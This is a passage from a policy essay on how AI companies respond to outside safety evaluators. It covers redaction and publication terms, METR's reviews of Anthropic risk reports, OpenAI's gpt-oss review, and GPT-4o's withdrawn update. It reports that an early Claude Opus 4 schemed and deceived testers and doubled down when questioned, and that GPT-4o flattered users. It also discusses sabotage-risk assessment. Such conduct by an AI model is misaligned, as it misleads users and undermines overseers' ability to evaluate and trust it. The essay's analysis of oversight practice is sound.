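| RAISE Act (New York, from 2027) | Much the same | Much the same | No |
| EU Code of Practice | A summary, and only where it helps to assess or reduce the risk | A full report, with any available evaluators' reports | Only in part |

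Of the three duties, the EU's comes closest to requiring companies to answer advice, but a vague reply could satisfy it. A company could write, "We considered the evaluator's findings and judged that they did not change our assessment," and that would explain how the input informed the decision. American judges rejected the EPA's reasoning on fine particles because it explained about as little. The company's explanation goes to the AI Office and not to the public, so the evaluator may never learn what the company wrote about its advice.

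### When Anthropic must have an outside review

Section 3.6 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is more specific than these laws about what outside reviewers should do. The latest version, 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026. It requires an external review only if a risk report meets two conditions at once:

- It covers a "highly capable" model. This means one that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or a situation in which AI progress has doubled in speed and the automation of research is plausibly a large part of the reason.
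- The public version is "significantly redacted", so that a reader could not meaningfully assess whether they agree with the company's conclusions.

Anthropic itself judges whether a model is highly capable. The second condition is harder to avoid, because the chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each find that a report meets it. At least 200 employees also receive the unredacted report and can object if the public version leaves out too much.

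Once a review is required, Anthropic proposes a reviewer, consults the board and obtains the Trust's approval. It sends the reviewer the report within a week of sending it to the board and the Trust, redacting only what the law requires or what it must to protect its legal rights. It then asks the reviewer to comment publicly within 30 days. The reviewer assesses the evidence, reasoning and redactions, sets out any disagreements and recommends ways to reduce the risk. Reviewers must keep details such as a model's size and cost secret, but may otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about Anthropic.

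The Trust gained the power to approve reviewers only in April 2026, with version 3.2 (Anthropic 2026, change log). It can reject a reviewer who seems too friendly, but it can't appoint a tougher one unless Anthropic proposes the name. The Trust can also request a review of any risk report, whether or not the two conditions apply, though that review may be private.

The policy also has rules on conflicts of interest. The reviewing organisation can't have a financial stake in Anthropic, and neither can the individual reviewers or anyone above them. Those people also can't be related to, in a relationship with or living with anyone at the company.

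The timing of the review is a weakness, because the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve a risk report before the board and the Trust receive it, and the reviewer's 30 days begin after that approval. Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders for informal comments earlier. It hopes that the full review will eventually be finished before the board and the Trust consider the report, but the chief executive could still have approved the report by then.

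Anthropic asks reviewers for recommendations, but section 3.6 does not commit Anthropic to answering them, even if a reviewer publishes them. The Energy Department, by comparison, has 45 days to accept or reject each recommendation from its nuclear safety board.

### From approval to redaction

The contracts between evaluators and developers have changed considerably in a year.

| Terms | What the company could do |
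|---|---|
| OpenAI's contract excerpts, November 2025 | Withhold written approval for publication |
| METR's review of the misalignment section of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report | Veto it, or redact any part |
| Anthropic's terms for embedded METR staff, October 2026 | Redact, but not veto |
| OpenAI's terms for embedded assessors, November 2026 | Redact confidential information and request a delay |

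OpenAI's 2025 contract excerpts set strict terms. One contract required an evaluator to submit any publication for "review and approval in writing". Its definition of confidential information covered the output of any model OpenAI had not yet released, the evaluator's own work and the terms of the contract, so the evaluator needed permission to criticise the approval clause in public. OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing the clause.

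Another, looser contract let researchers publish results from a generally available model without approval, and most other information stopped being confidential after two years. An evaluator could use that freedom to warn customers about a model after its release, but not to argue publicly for delaying the release.

OpenAI said it reviewed publications for confidentiality and accuracy, and cited several that had been released, including METR's report on GPT-5 and Apollo Research's on o1. It offered to pay every assessor and never made payment depend on the results. There is no public evidence that OpenAI used its right of approval to suppress a report, but if it had, the public might not know.

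The same difficulty applies to a veto. METR is a nonprofit that tests frontier models and reviews developers' safety claims. Its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic could veto or redact the work. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during Anthropic's pre-publication check. This is good evidence about that review but little evidence of how Anthropic would have treated a more damaging one, because readers see only the reviews that a company with a veto allows.

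Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it was giving six METR staff access much like that of its own employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. The company said it wanted outsiders to see and report on material relevant to its safety work that it could not publish because it would help malicious users or competitors. Its other evaluators, including SecureBio and Accenture, have less access and more limited rights to publish.

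OpenAI's four embedded assessors (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) also publish independently, within similar limits. The right to request a delay is reasonable if a report describes a weakness that the company is still fixing. But even a two-week delay could make a report useless if it argues against a release.

A company that can redact an evaluator's report but not veto its publication can't suppress the whole report, and the evaluator can tell readers that something is missing. How much this helps depends on what the company removes.

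### What a redaction statement can tell readers

In a redaction statement, an evaluator says what was removed from its report and whether the removals affect its conclusions. METR puts one near the top of its reports. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR said in one sentence that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had not redacted anything important to METR's conclusions.

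In the invented case, the company might remove the exact rewording that got the model to help with malware. The evaluator could then write, "The company removed the wording we used. Readers do not need it to judge our finding of 6 in 50." That redaction protects the public, and readers lose almost nothing. If the company instead removed the 6 in 50, readers would know only that the evaluator was worried.

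METR set out a fuller test in October 2025. Anthropic had written a report arguing that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models were very unlikely to sabotage its work or cause a catastrophe by acting on their own. It gave METR the full version and the public version, and asked for a public opinion on the difference. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) judged the redactions by four criteria, which section 3.6 now also uses:

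1. Scope: what kind of information is missing, and how much of it.
2. Justification: whether the reviewer agrees with the company's stated reasons.
3. Balance: whether the redactions weigh the company's legitimate interests fairly against the public's interest in transparency.
4. Materiality: whether the missing information matters to any of the reviewer's disagreements with the report.

The redactions did well on all four. They were small, and Anthropic had marked each one where it occurred, so readers could be sure nothing was missing elsewhere. Most concerned how the company trained its models and filtered their training data. METR agreed that publishing these details could help competitors or people planning misuse, and thought doing so would have added little to transparency.

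METR objected to one redaction, which removed Anthropic's evidence that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than an earlier model. METR needed that evidence to explain its own view, so it recommended that the public version summarise what was missing. Anthropic added a statement that it had given METR both an estimate of the increase in computing power behind Opus 4 and some details about how Opus 4.1 differed. The estimate and details stayed secret, which METR thought appropriate, but readers now knew what kind of evidence METR had relied on.

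METR (2026) used the same criteria in March 2026 for a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. The criteria only cover passages that somebody wrote and then removed, so they miss awkward evidence that a company leaves out of the first draft. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covered Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, had no specific redactions to assess, although the risk report relied partly on evidence that the public couldn't see. METR had also seen material in 2025 that it could not publish, including Anthropic's answers to a checklist of its main assumptions.

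A public version can also sound more certain than the private one. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research by a significant factor, though less than two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and it considered a higher figure plausible. Both versions can be accurate, but a reader of the public one would have thought the question more settled than Anthropic did. Readers learned of the difference only because METR had both versions and was free to write about it.

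Reviewers' reports also change during these exchanges. For the February 2026 report, METR (2026) published both its original review and an updated one, with a list of the differences. This takes little effort and preserves the advice as first given, and other evaluators could easily do the same.

### The November 2026 assessment

METR's biggest test of these arrangements so far was an investigation of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. If AI helps to build better AI, which then helps even more, progress could become too fast to oversee. The work began in August, before Anthropic announced its new terms for evaluators. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), it took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff just over eleven weeks and included about fifteen interviews. METR saw internal benchmark scores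 and figures on training compute, staffing and the company's own use of AI. Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR did not ask to try the unreleased models.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They guessed that AI was responsible for roughly 80% of the acceleration. They were very uncertain, and would not have been surprised if the rate of improvement had increased by a factor of 1.3 or 3 instead.

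The redaction statement in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) is much less reassuring than METR's earlier ones. METR could freely share its main conclusions, but Anthropic had removed more than half of the evidence METR found most informative for them. METR added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though some of the removed evidence was hard to describe without revealing its contents.

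Here is how the two sets of redactions compare on the four criteria. In 2025 METR judged cuts to Anthropic's report, and in 2026 Anthropic made the cuts to METR's report.

| Criterion | October 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Small, and marked in the text | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |
| Justification | Preventing misuse and protecting commercial secrets. METR agreed. | Keeping other developers from speeding up. METR reported this reason without endorsing it. |
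| Balance | Reasonable, according to METR | Readers must rely on METR's judgment "much more than would be ideal" |
| Materiality | Mattered on one point, which Anthropic then described | Mattered to METR's main conclusions about risk |

The statement worked as a warning, because anyone who read the first paragraph knew that important evidence was missing and who had removed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, had a milder statement that the text described every redaction important to its conclusions. A reader could tell from the two statements which document to treat more cautiously.

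But a label can't replace the evidence. The main public measure is an index that combines many benchmarks into a single score. Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other ways of analysing the same data give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. Readers could therefore see either a modest acceleration or a near-tripling of the pace. METR had more evidence for choosing between these readings, but Anthropic removed most of it.

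The missing evidence also matters for section 3.6, because it bears on whether Anthropic must have an external reviewer. One way a model can count as highly capable is if automated research doubles the pace of progress. If Anthropic concludes that it has reached that point, its next significantly redacted risk report will need an external review.

### Anthropic's reason, and the critics

Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Brinsa reported that Sam McCandlish, the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster.

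This argument is stronger than it may sound, because METR was investigating the danger that AI progress becomes too fast to control, and a detailed account of how one company doubled its pace might help others do the same. When an evaluator finds a way to get malware from a model, it can usually publish the success rate without the method. Evidence of acceleration is harder to separate from the method, since showing which parts of the research have sped up also shows rivals where to invest.

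But a company that cared only about its lead could cite the same facts to justify secrecy, and outsiders can't tell which motive is at work. The redactions also remove some of what governments most need to know. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks that might stop the acceleration from continuing. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting the report at all. That seems fair, because no law obliged Anthropic to give METR access.

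Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, had argued for a higher standard six weeks before the assessment appeared. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), she accepts that outside scientists will have to trust evaluators not to lie, but says they should not also have to trust evaluators' judgment on difficult scientific questions. If evaluators publish their evidence and methods, she argues, others can tell a careful investigation from a sloppy one, and companies will find it harder to get away with hiring a friendly evaluator.

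Cotra also wants developers to learn from each other's published evidence, because they rarely share details in private. Anthropic wants to prevent this, but the two positions conflict less than they seem to. Cotra mainly has in mind safety practices, such as how a company monitors its models, and it would be good if rivals copied those. Anthropic's argument applies to evidence about speed, and would be much weaker as a reason to remove evidence about safeguards.

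An expiry date on redactions would help with evidence about speed. How Anthropic organised its research in 2026 will probably be of little use to a competitor by 2028, and one of OpenAI's 2025 contracts already released most information after two years. Evidence published then would be too late to influence current decisions, but it would show whether METR's judgment had been sound, and so how far to trust its next redacted report.

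### How independent is METR?

The more evidence a company removes, the more readers depend on the evaluator's independence. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) says flatly that it is not. The essay appeared in September, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that some regulators place inside banks.

Gyges makes four main complaints:

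- METR itself says that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and it works from a building that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit.
- It has about 35 employees, only some of whom evaluate models, while Anthropic employs thousands of people.
- It refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, which is worth a lot of money. Its recent funding also includes $10 million from a RAND programme paid for by Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic.
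- Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes, whereas a bank can't send its supervisor home.

The complaint about funding is the most speculative. Gyges suspects that the donors expected the RAND money to reach METR, but admits to having no proof. The number of staff matters less for answering a single question, such as the speed of research, than for continuously supervising a whole company. On social ties, Anthropic's own policy treats family, romantic and household relationships as disqualifying. METR could check its reviewers against that list and publish the result, or hire an accounting firm to do the check, as Gyges suggests.

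METR's November reports are some evidence on the other side. METR published a higher estimate than Anthropic had given the public in August, and said prominently that Anthropic had removed most of the best evidence. But the conclusion was not unwelcome, because Amodei had been warning since September that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, and Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's findings. A report that called for stopping a profitable release would be a harder test, and none of METR's published work on Anthropic has done that yet.

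Gyges is right about authority, since a bank supervisor has legal powers while METR has only a contract. An evaluator that expects to need access again next year has a reason to be tactful, even if everyone involved is honest, and redaction rights don't remove that pressure.

Readers would depend less on METR if someone else with no stake in Anthropic read the full report. On 27 November 2026 Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions. Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused to hand over the unredacted report or the missing information. In the reply, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (2026), White accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

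Byrne (2026) answered the same day in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. He accepted that there was a case for keeping commercial secrets out of print, but pointed out that Anthropic could still show them to a parliamentary committee in confidence. He asked for a copy on those terms by 11 December. In the United States, Mowshowitz backs a proposal for Congress to subpoena the company.

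Byrne's distinction let Congress read the whole of Roth's airport audit while the public read a redacted version. Anthropic would need a different argument for withholding evidence from a committee of MPs, since the committee is not a rival developer. The company could reasonably worry about leaks, and few MPs could judge a training metric without help. A technical adviser to the committee, bound by the same confidentiality terms as METR's staff, could check whether the missing evidence supports METR's conclusions and report back without revealing it.

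## How AI developers have answered outside advice they did not follow

Confidentiality terms keep most of the safety advice AI developers receive private, so outsiders know of only a handful of cases in which a developer did not follow it. These cases are not a representative sample, because companies chose to publish several of them, a newspaper uncovered one, and another came out in court.

The fullest record concerns gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, two open-weight models that OpenAI released in August 2025. Anyone can download and modify an open-weight model. OpenAI can't withdraw the models or add a filter afterwards, so safety advice was of little use unless it arrived before the release.

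### The gpt-oss review

OpenAI's staff tested whether someone could retrain the larger model to help make biological or chemical weapons, or to carry out cyberattacks. They trained the model to stop refusing dangerous requests, then trained one version on biology material from human experts and another on hacking exercises. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal OpenAI panel, concluded that neither version reached the "High" level of danger in the company's Preparedness Framework.

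OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to check how it had retrained a model to test its safety, because a half-hearted attempt would have made the model look safer than it was. The reviewers read an early draft of the research paper and details of the training data, and questioned the authors for an hour. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), they made 22 recommendations and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 they had marked as urgent.

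Some changes were substantial. OpenAI added training data on finding mistakes in laboratory procedures and built a new test of that skill from procedures not available online. Other changes only made the paper clearer.

METR published its own account of what happened to its 17 recommendations, 6 of them urgent.

| What METR recommended | Adopted, by METR's count | Urgent ones adopted |
|---|---|---|
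| Better ways to draw out dangerous abilities | 5 of 7 | 4 of 4 |
| More tests | 2 of 6 | 1 of 1 |
| A safeguard | 0 of 1 | None made |
| Other information | 1 of 3 | 0 of 1 |
| Total | 8 of 17 | 5 of 6 |

METR also writes that OpenAI had indicated it adopted 9 of the 17 recommendations, one more than METR's table shows. The difference probably comes from METR's urgent request for clear criteria for calling a model "High". OpenAI lists this request among the recommendations it implemented, because it "clarified the preparedness criteria", while METR counts it as only partly addressed.

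The totals are also puzzling. If METR made 17 of the 22 recommendations, the other reviewers made 5, yet they must have made 6 of the 12 urgent ones. Perhaps OpenAI merged overlapping recommendations. A numbered list of every recommendation, with the reviewer's name and the company's answer beside each, would have avoided the confusion and taken about a page.

METR had a good reason to press for the criteria. An earlier OpenAI model, o3, had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, so a model's rating could depend heavily on the fourth, ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can find what went wrong in a laboratory procedure. OpenAI replied that it makes these judgments through "a holistic process". When METR raised the matter again after publication, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biological and chemical danger, but it did not share them or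 explain how it had registered them.

Without seeing the thresholds, METR could not tell how close gpt-oss-120b had come to the line, or if the line had moved.

### Three urgent recommendations that OpenAI rejected

The model card gives reasons for rejecting three urgent recommendations. It doesn't name the reviewers who made them, and none of the three recommendations clearly matches any on METR's list of six.

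| Recommendation | OpenAI's reason | Does it answer the advice? |
|---|---|---|
| In every test, let the model make several attempts and keep the best | It had tried this in some experiments and expected little gain from repeating all the tests | Partly. A figure from those experiments would have let the reviewer check the prediction. |
| Drop ProtocolQA from the danger criteria, because it covers real laboratory problems imperfectly | The test gave a unique signal, and wider changes to the criteria were out of scope for this release | Partly. It defends the test but not its weight in the final judgment. |
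| Measure how much an open model could add by handling the requests that closed models refuse | Closed models seldom refuse the harmless stand-in tasks that OpenAI uses, so the comparison would show little | Yes, for those tasks. The question about real malicious requests stays open. |

All three answers are better than the vague replies that American courts have rejected, because each gives a reason specific to the recommendation. The answer on ProtocolQA needs the most care, because keeping a safety test can make an assessment less cautious. If a model must do well on every test before it counts as dangerous, keeping the one that models fail makes a "High" rating less likely.

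OpenAI left a stronger defence out of its reply. Its new test, TroubleshootingBench, covers a similar skill using 52 procedures that scientists wrote from their own work. OpenAI set the threshold at 36.4%, the score of a strong expert among the 12 who took the test, and none of its models reached that score. The model might therefore have stayed below "High" even without ProtocolQA.

OpenAI did not adopt eight other recommendations, and the card does not explain why. METR says OpenAI explained its refusals to the reviewers, but readers can't judge those explanations.

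### What the reviewers could not recommend

OpenAI limited the reviewers to recommendations about additional tests or better ways of drawing out dangerous abilities. Each recommendation had to be relevant to catastrophic risk, and OpenAI had to be able to carry it out within 14 business days using data it could obtain.

These rules excluded the most important recommendation a reviewer might want to make, to keep the model's weights private. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release them. It also could not propose a slower study, such as a three-month trial of untrained volunteers attempting harmless laboratory work with the model's help. An earlier version of the rules had allowed advice on safeguards, and METR made one such suggestion, which OpenAI did not adopt.

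OpenAI's assumptions about attackers narrowed the review further. For example, a biology start-up might retrain the model extensively for legitimate work and publish the new version, which others could then misuse. METR says this scenario was out of scope because the start-up would have more resources than the attackers OpenAI had in mind.

Some limits were reasonable, since OpenAI had a release to prepare and METR's expertise lies in testing models. A narrow technical question probably got better answers than a broad one. But the 50% adoption rate only shows how OpenAI treated advice on its method. It doesn't show that the reviewers thought the release was wise, much as the vote on Study 302 didn't show what the FDA's advisers thought about amyloid.

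METR's contract required OpenAI's approval to publish, and METR made one material edit at OpenAI's request. It removed a comparison between the final paper and an earlier draft, which OpenAI considers confidential. The comparison was meant to show how OpenAI had responded to advice on the danger criteria. METR says its conclusions did not change, but readers lost part of the history of the one urgent recommendation that METR considers unfinished.

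OpenAI gave a fuller answer to SecureBio, which had found that a retrained gpt-oss-120b generally did better on biological tasks than DeepSeek R1-0528, then the most capable open-weight model available. The finding suggested that releasing the OpenAI model could give attackers something new. OpenAI then compared its model with two newer Chinese models, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, and found them competitive with it. It concluded that the release was unlikely to significantly advance the dangerous abilities of open models.

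This was new evidence on the point in dispute, though it would have been stronger if SecureBio had run the comparison. OpenAI's argument also depends on what its competitors had already released, so it supports the claim that gpt-oss added little danger but does not show that open models of this kind are safe.

### Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4

Apollo Research specialises in testing whether models deceive people in pursuit of a goal. In 2025 Anthropic hired it to test an early version of Claude Opus 4. Apollo reported that the model schemed and deceived people "at such high rates" that Anthropic should not deploy it inside or outside the company. All Global News' *Claude Opus 4 Release Delayed* adds that the model tended to "double down on its deception" when the testers asked follow-up questions.

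The public knows about the advice because Anthropic disclosed it in its safety report, the *System Card* (2025), as Fortune (2025) pointed out. Anthropic published the report with the finished model on 22 May 2025. Google and OpenAI had recently drawn criticism for publishing such reports late or not at all.

Anthropic did not release the version Apollo had tested. It said that early versions had been much too willing to follow harmful instructions in the system prompt, the text a business writes to set up the model for its own use. Anthropic trained later versions to resist such instructions, and its own staff assessed the result. It also released the model with its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards as a precaution, but these mainly protect against theft of the model and misuse for weapons, so they did not address Apollo's advice.

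It is debatable whether Anthropic overruled Apollo. Apollo advised against deploying a particular version of the model, and Anthropic did not release that version to the public. But Apollo did not test the final version, so no outside group that had seen the original problem could confirm that Anthropic had fixed it. Apollo also advised against using the earlier version inside the company, and it is much less clear how Anthropic responded to that advice.

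One commenter discussing the post *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* called it "a strange choice" not to hire Apollo again for the final tests after such a warning, but thought companies that never admit such risks were far worse. That comparison is fair, because Anthropic published a damaging sentence that it could probably have left out without anyone noticing.

*Notes on Claude 4 System Card* argues that when an audit turns up many obvious problems, they can hide subtler ones and leave the auditors little time to look for them. If the early model deceived people mostly because it obeyed its system prompt too readily, Apollo may have learned little about any other reason the model had to deceive them. On that view, a second outside test would have been nearly as useful as the first. The writer still thought the released model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

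Developers often finish a model only shortly before they release it, which leaves little time for a second test. But Anthropic could have sent Apollo the later version and asked it to repeat only the tests that had caused the alarm, much as OpenAI later sent SecureBio updated versions of GPT-6.2 Astra.

### A conclusion METR shared and an argument it rejected

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are a different kind of advice. METR judged how well Anthropic had argued that models already in use were safe enough, so Anthropic could respond by correcting the argument without changing the models.

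In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable model it had, was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR agreed, but found the evidence in the report "inadequate to establish this". It would probably have disagreed if it had known only what Anthropic presented. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that emerged after the model's release, including METR's own tests and the lack of any public report that the model had automated an important field.

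METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* described several problems as "significant". According to the review, Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff, which is too few to support a confident claim. Even if Anthropic had picked the 16 at random and all of them had answered no when asked if the model could do a researcher's job, as many as 17% of its staff might still have said yes ($1 - 0.05^{1/16}$, at 95% confidence). Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no.

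METR also objected that the survey's answer options were too coarse, that its framing was poor, and that people find it hard to answer questions of this kind accurately, as METR's earlier research had shown. It recommended a bigger sample and finer options, and asked Anthropic to report other evidence that might give an earlier warning.

The most serious objection was that Anthropic's argument considered only the danger from AI that fully automates research, when AI could speed up research a great deal before then. A flawed survey is easy to repeat, but even a perfect survey about full automation would have left out this part of the risk.

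Anthropic responded by preparing changes to the report. METR wrote an updated review to cover them and expected the public version to follow. But it told readers to rely on its original review, because that review assessed the report as Anthropic first wrote it.

Two months earlier, the two organisations had followed a similar process with a report on whether Opus 4.6 might sabotage Anthropic's work. METR (2026) published reviews of the 11 February version and of a revised one that Anthropic sent on 3 March. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers the March version, found the evidence generally clear but said more analysis would help in places.

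Revising a document in response to criticism is useful, and often better than writing a letter of reply, but it shows readers what the company accepted without explaining why it rejected the rest. If Anthropic had left METR's point about partial automation out of the revision, for example, readers would not know whether the company disagreed, ran out of time or thought the point unimportant.

The timing had also worsened since 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* came out together with two reviews, one by METR and one by an internal team. METR says Anthropic had also shown it a draft of the internal review and the evidence Anthropic had used to decide that Claude Opus 4 had not passed a danger threshold for autonomy. Readers could compare the company's case with both sets of objections on the day it appeared. METR's review of the February 2026 report, by contrast, is dated 8 May.

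### Had Anthropic crossed its warning threshold?

METR's objection about partial automation became more important in August, when Anthropic said in its next risk report that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code the company added to its products, and that AI had made its research significantly faster. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that the company did not yet believe the research was going twice as fast.

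Under Anthropic's policy, a doubling of the pace is a warning threshold if automated research is a plausible cause. The baseline is the fastest pace Anthropic sustained before AI contributed much to the research (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*).

On 5 November METR published its review of this part of the August report. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

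| Who | What they said about the threshold |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, publicly, August 2026 | The speed-up is less than a factor of two |
| Anthropic, in the private version | The best estimate is just below two and is more likely too high than too low, but the true figure could be above two |
| METR, 5 November | The July models had plausibly crossed it |
| Anthropic, in its filing to sell shares to the public | The company "may imminently meet" it |
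| Cotra, 6 November | Anthropic appears to have crossed it already |

Brinsa reports that METR used figures from the private version to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR was right, because nobody can measure the pace of research precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2.

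The disagreement was mostly about what a company should assume when it can't tell whether it has crossed a threshold. An early warning should come early, but if Anthropic waits until it is confident that the pace has doubled, it will probably announce the doubling some time after it happens. OpenAI has sometimes been more cautious, treating a model as dangerous because it could not rule the danger out.

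Anthropic also had reasons not to declare the threshold crossed. It thought its best estimate was more likely too high than too low, and METR agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk. If a company declared a threshold crossed whenever somebody found that plausible, the threshold would soon mean very little. Crossing this threshold can also oblige Anthropic to commission an external review.

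Some of the difference also comes from the dates. METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before was for October, while the August report covered models from July. The company could have been slightly below the threshold in summer and above it by autumn. Cotra, who had no part in METR's investigation and did not see the unredacted report, was judging the company's position at the later date.

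Anthropic's position has moved towards METR's, since "may imminently meet" is much closer to "plausibly crossed" than the August wording was. But the phrase still puts the crossing in the future, so Anthropic has not answered METR's point about July. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, complained more broadly that Anthropic conceded versions of his objections at several points in the August document and then reached the same conclusions as if it had not. An organisation that accepts a criticism should say either what changed as a result or why nothing needed to.

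METR's review appeared nearly twelve weeks after the August report, and until then the public had only Anthropic's statement that the factor was below two. If the report and review had come out together, as they did in 2025, the public could have seen the disagreement from the start.

### OpenAI's adult mode

A council of experts on mental health and child development advises OpenAI on how ChatGPT affects people. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) promises the members regular meetings and adds, "We remain responsible for the decisions we make". That describes an adviser's role accurately, but OpenAI did not commit to answering the council's advice or publishing it.

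The council's best-known advice concerned "adult mode", a plan to let adults have erotic conversations with ChatGPT.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 14 October 2025 | OpenAI introduces the council. Hours later its chief executive, Sam Altman, announces the adult feature without warning staff. |
| January 2026 | OpenAI briefs the council on the plan, and every member objects. |
| Early March 2026 | OpenAI postpones the launch, which it had planned for the first quarter. |
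| 25 March 2026 | The Financial Times reports that OpenAI has put the plan on hold indefinitely. |
| September 2026 | The feature still has no launch date. |

The Wall Street Journal revealed that OpenAI's council of wellbeing advisors had objected to the company's plan for an erotic mode in ChatGPT. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, the members argued that AI erotica could make people emotionally dependent on the chatbot, and that children would find ways to use it. One member mentioned users who had killed themselves after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT, and warned that OpenAI could create a "sexy suicide coach". The company had already told the council that it intended to go ahead.

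OpenAI's software for estimating users' ages had at times classified about 12% of minors as adults. At that rate, about 12 million of its roughly 100 million weekly users under 18 would have access to adult mode. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*, OpenAI replied that its system performed to industry standards and that no such system could be foolproof.

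Both statements may be true, but neither answers the objection. The industry standard might be too low for a product with this many young users, and a system can be far from foolproof and still have an error rate well below 12%. OpenAI could have named an error rate it would accept, or said it would wait until the rate fell below a certain level. Its reported answer also did not address emotional dependence, which would affect adults whose age the software had judged correctly.

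In March OpenAI said it was postponing the launch to "focus on work that is a higher priority for more users". The Decoder reported that internal concerns and technical difficulties also contributed, and that the company still planned to release the feature. Later that month OpenAI decided to wait for long-term research, after employees and investors raised concerns (The Decoder, *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags*). According to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), this was OpenAI's third major product reversal in a week, after it closed its video app and a planned investment by Disney collapsed.

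The Brazilian newspaper A Crítica found in September that ChatGPT was still restricting erotic requests (*ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos*, 2026). So although OpenAI had overruled its council, it was doing what the council wanted for the time being.

It is unclear whether the council's advice influenced OpenAI's decision. OpenAI kept preparing the feature for weeks after hearing the council's objections, and changed course when staff and investors were also unhappy and the company was dropping other projects. But the council's warnings may have strengthened the objections from everyone else. A short written reply to the council in January would have made it possible to tell whether its advice had an effect.

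The public knows the council's views only through news reports, which don't show whether any member would have supported a limited version, who made the final decision to shelve the plan, or what research result would revive it. Without knowing that result, the council can't know when to expect the subject again. Axon's ethics board had a similar experience when the company announced its armed drones over the board's objections, but its members published their reasons themselves.

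### Testers' doubts about GPT-4o

OpenAI has openly admitted that it was wrong to go against its testers when it updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic, which means it flattered users and agreed with them too readily, even when they described harmful plans or beliefs. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later.

In an explanation published on 2 May, OpenAI said that its standard tests and a trial with a small group of users had gone well, but that some expert testers had felt something about the model's behaviour was slightly off. The company relied on the favourable results and launched the model. None of its standard launch tests measured sycophancy, so the good results were not evidence against the testers' concern.

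These testers worked with the company, so this was not independent outside advice, but the case is still useful because their doubts were so poorly defined. A list of required reasons works best when the adviser has made a specific finding, such as 6 successes in 50 attempts. An adviser who can only say that a model seems wrong is easy to overrule, and will often be mistaken. OpenAI could have asked the testers for examples and spent a few days measuring what the examples had in common.

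OpenAI later promised to give more weight to this kind of testing, and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a launch even when the metrics looked good. It did not name the person who had approved the update, but within a week of the launch it described the warning, its reason for going ahead and its mistake, which few of the organisations in earlier sections did.

### The committee that asked for delays

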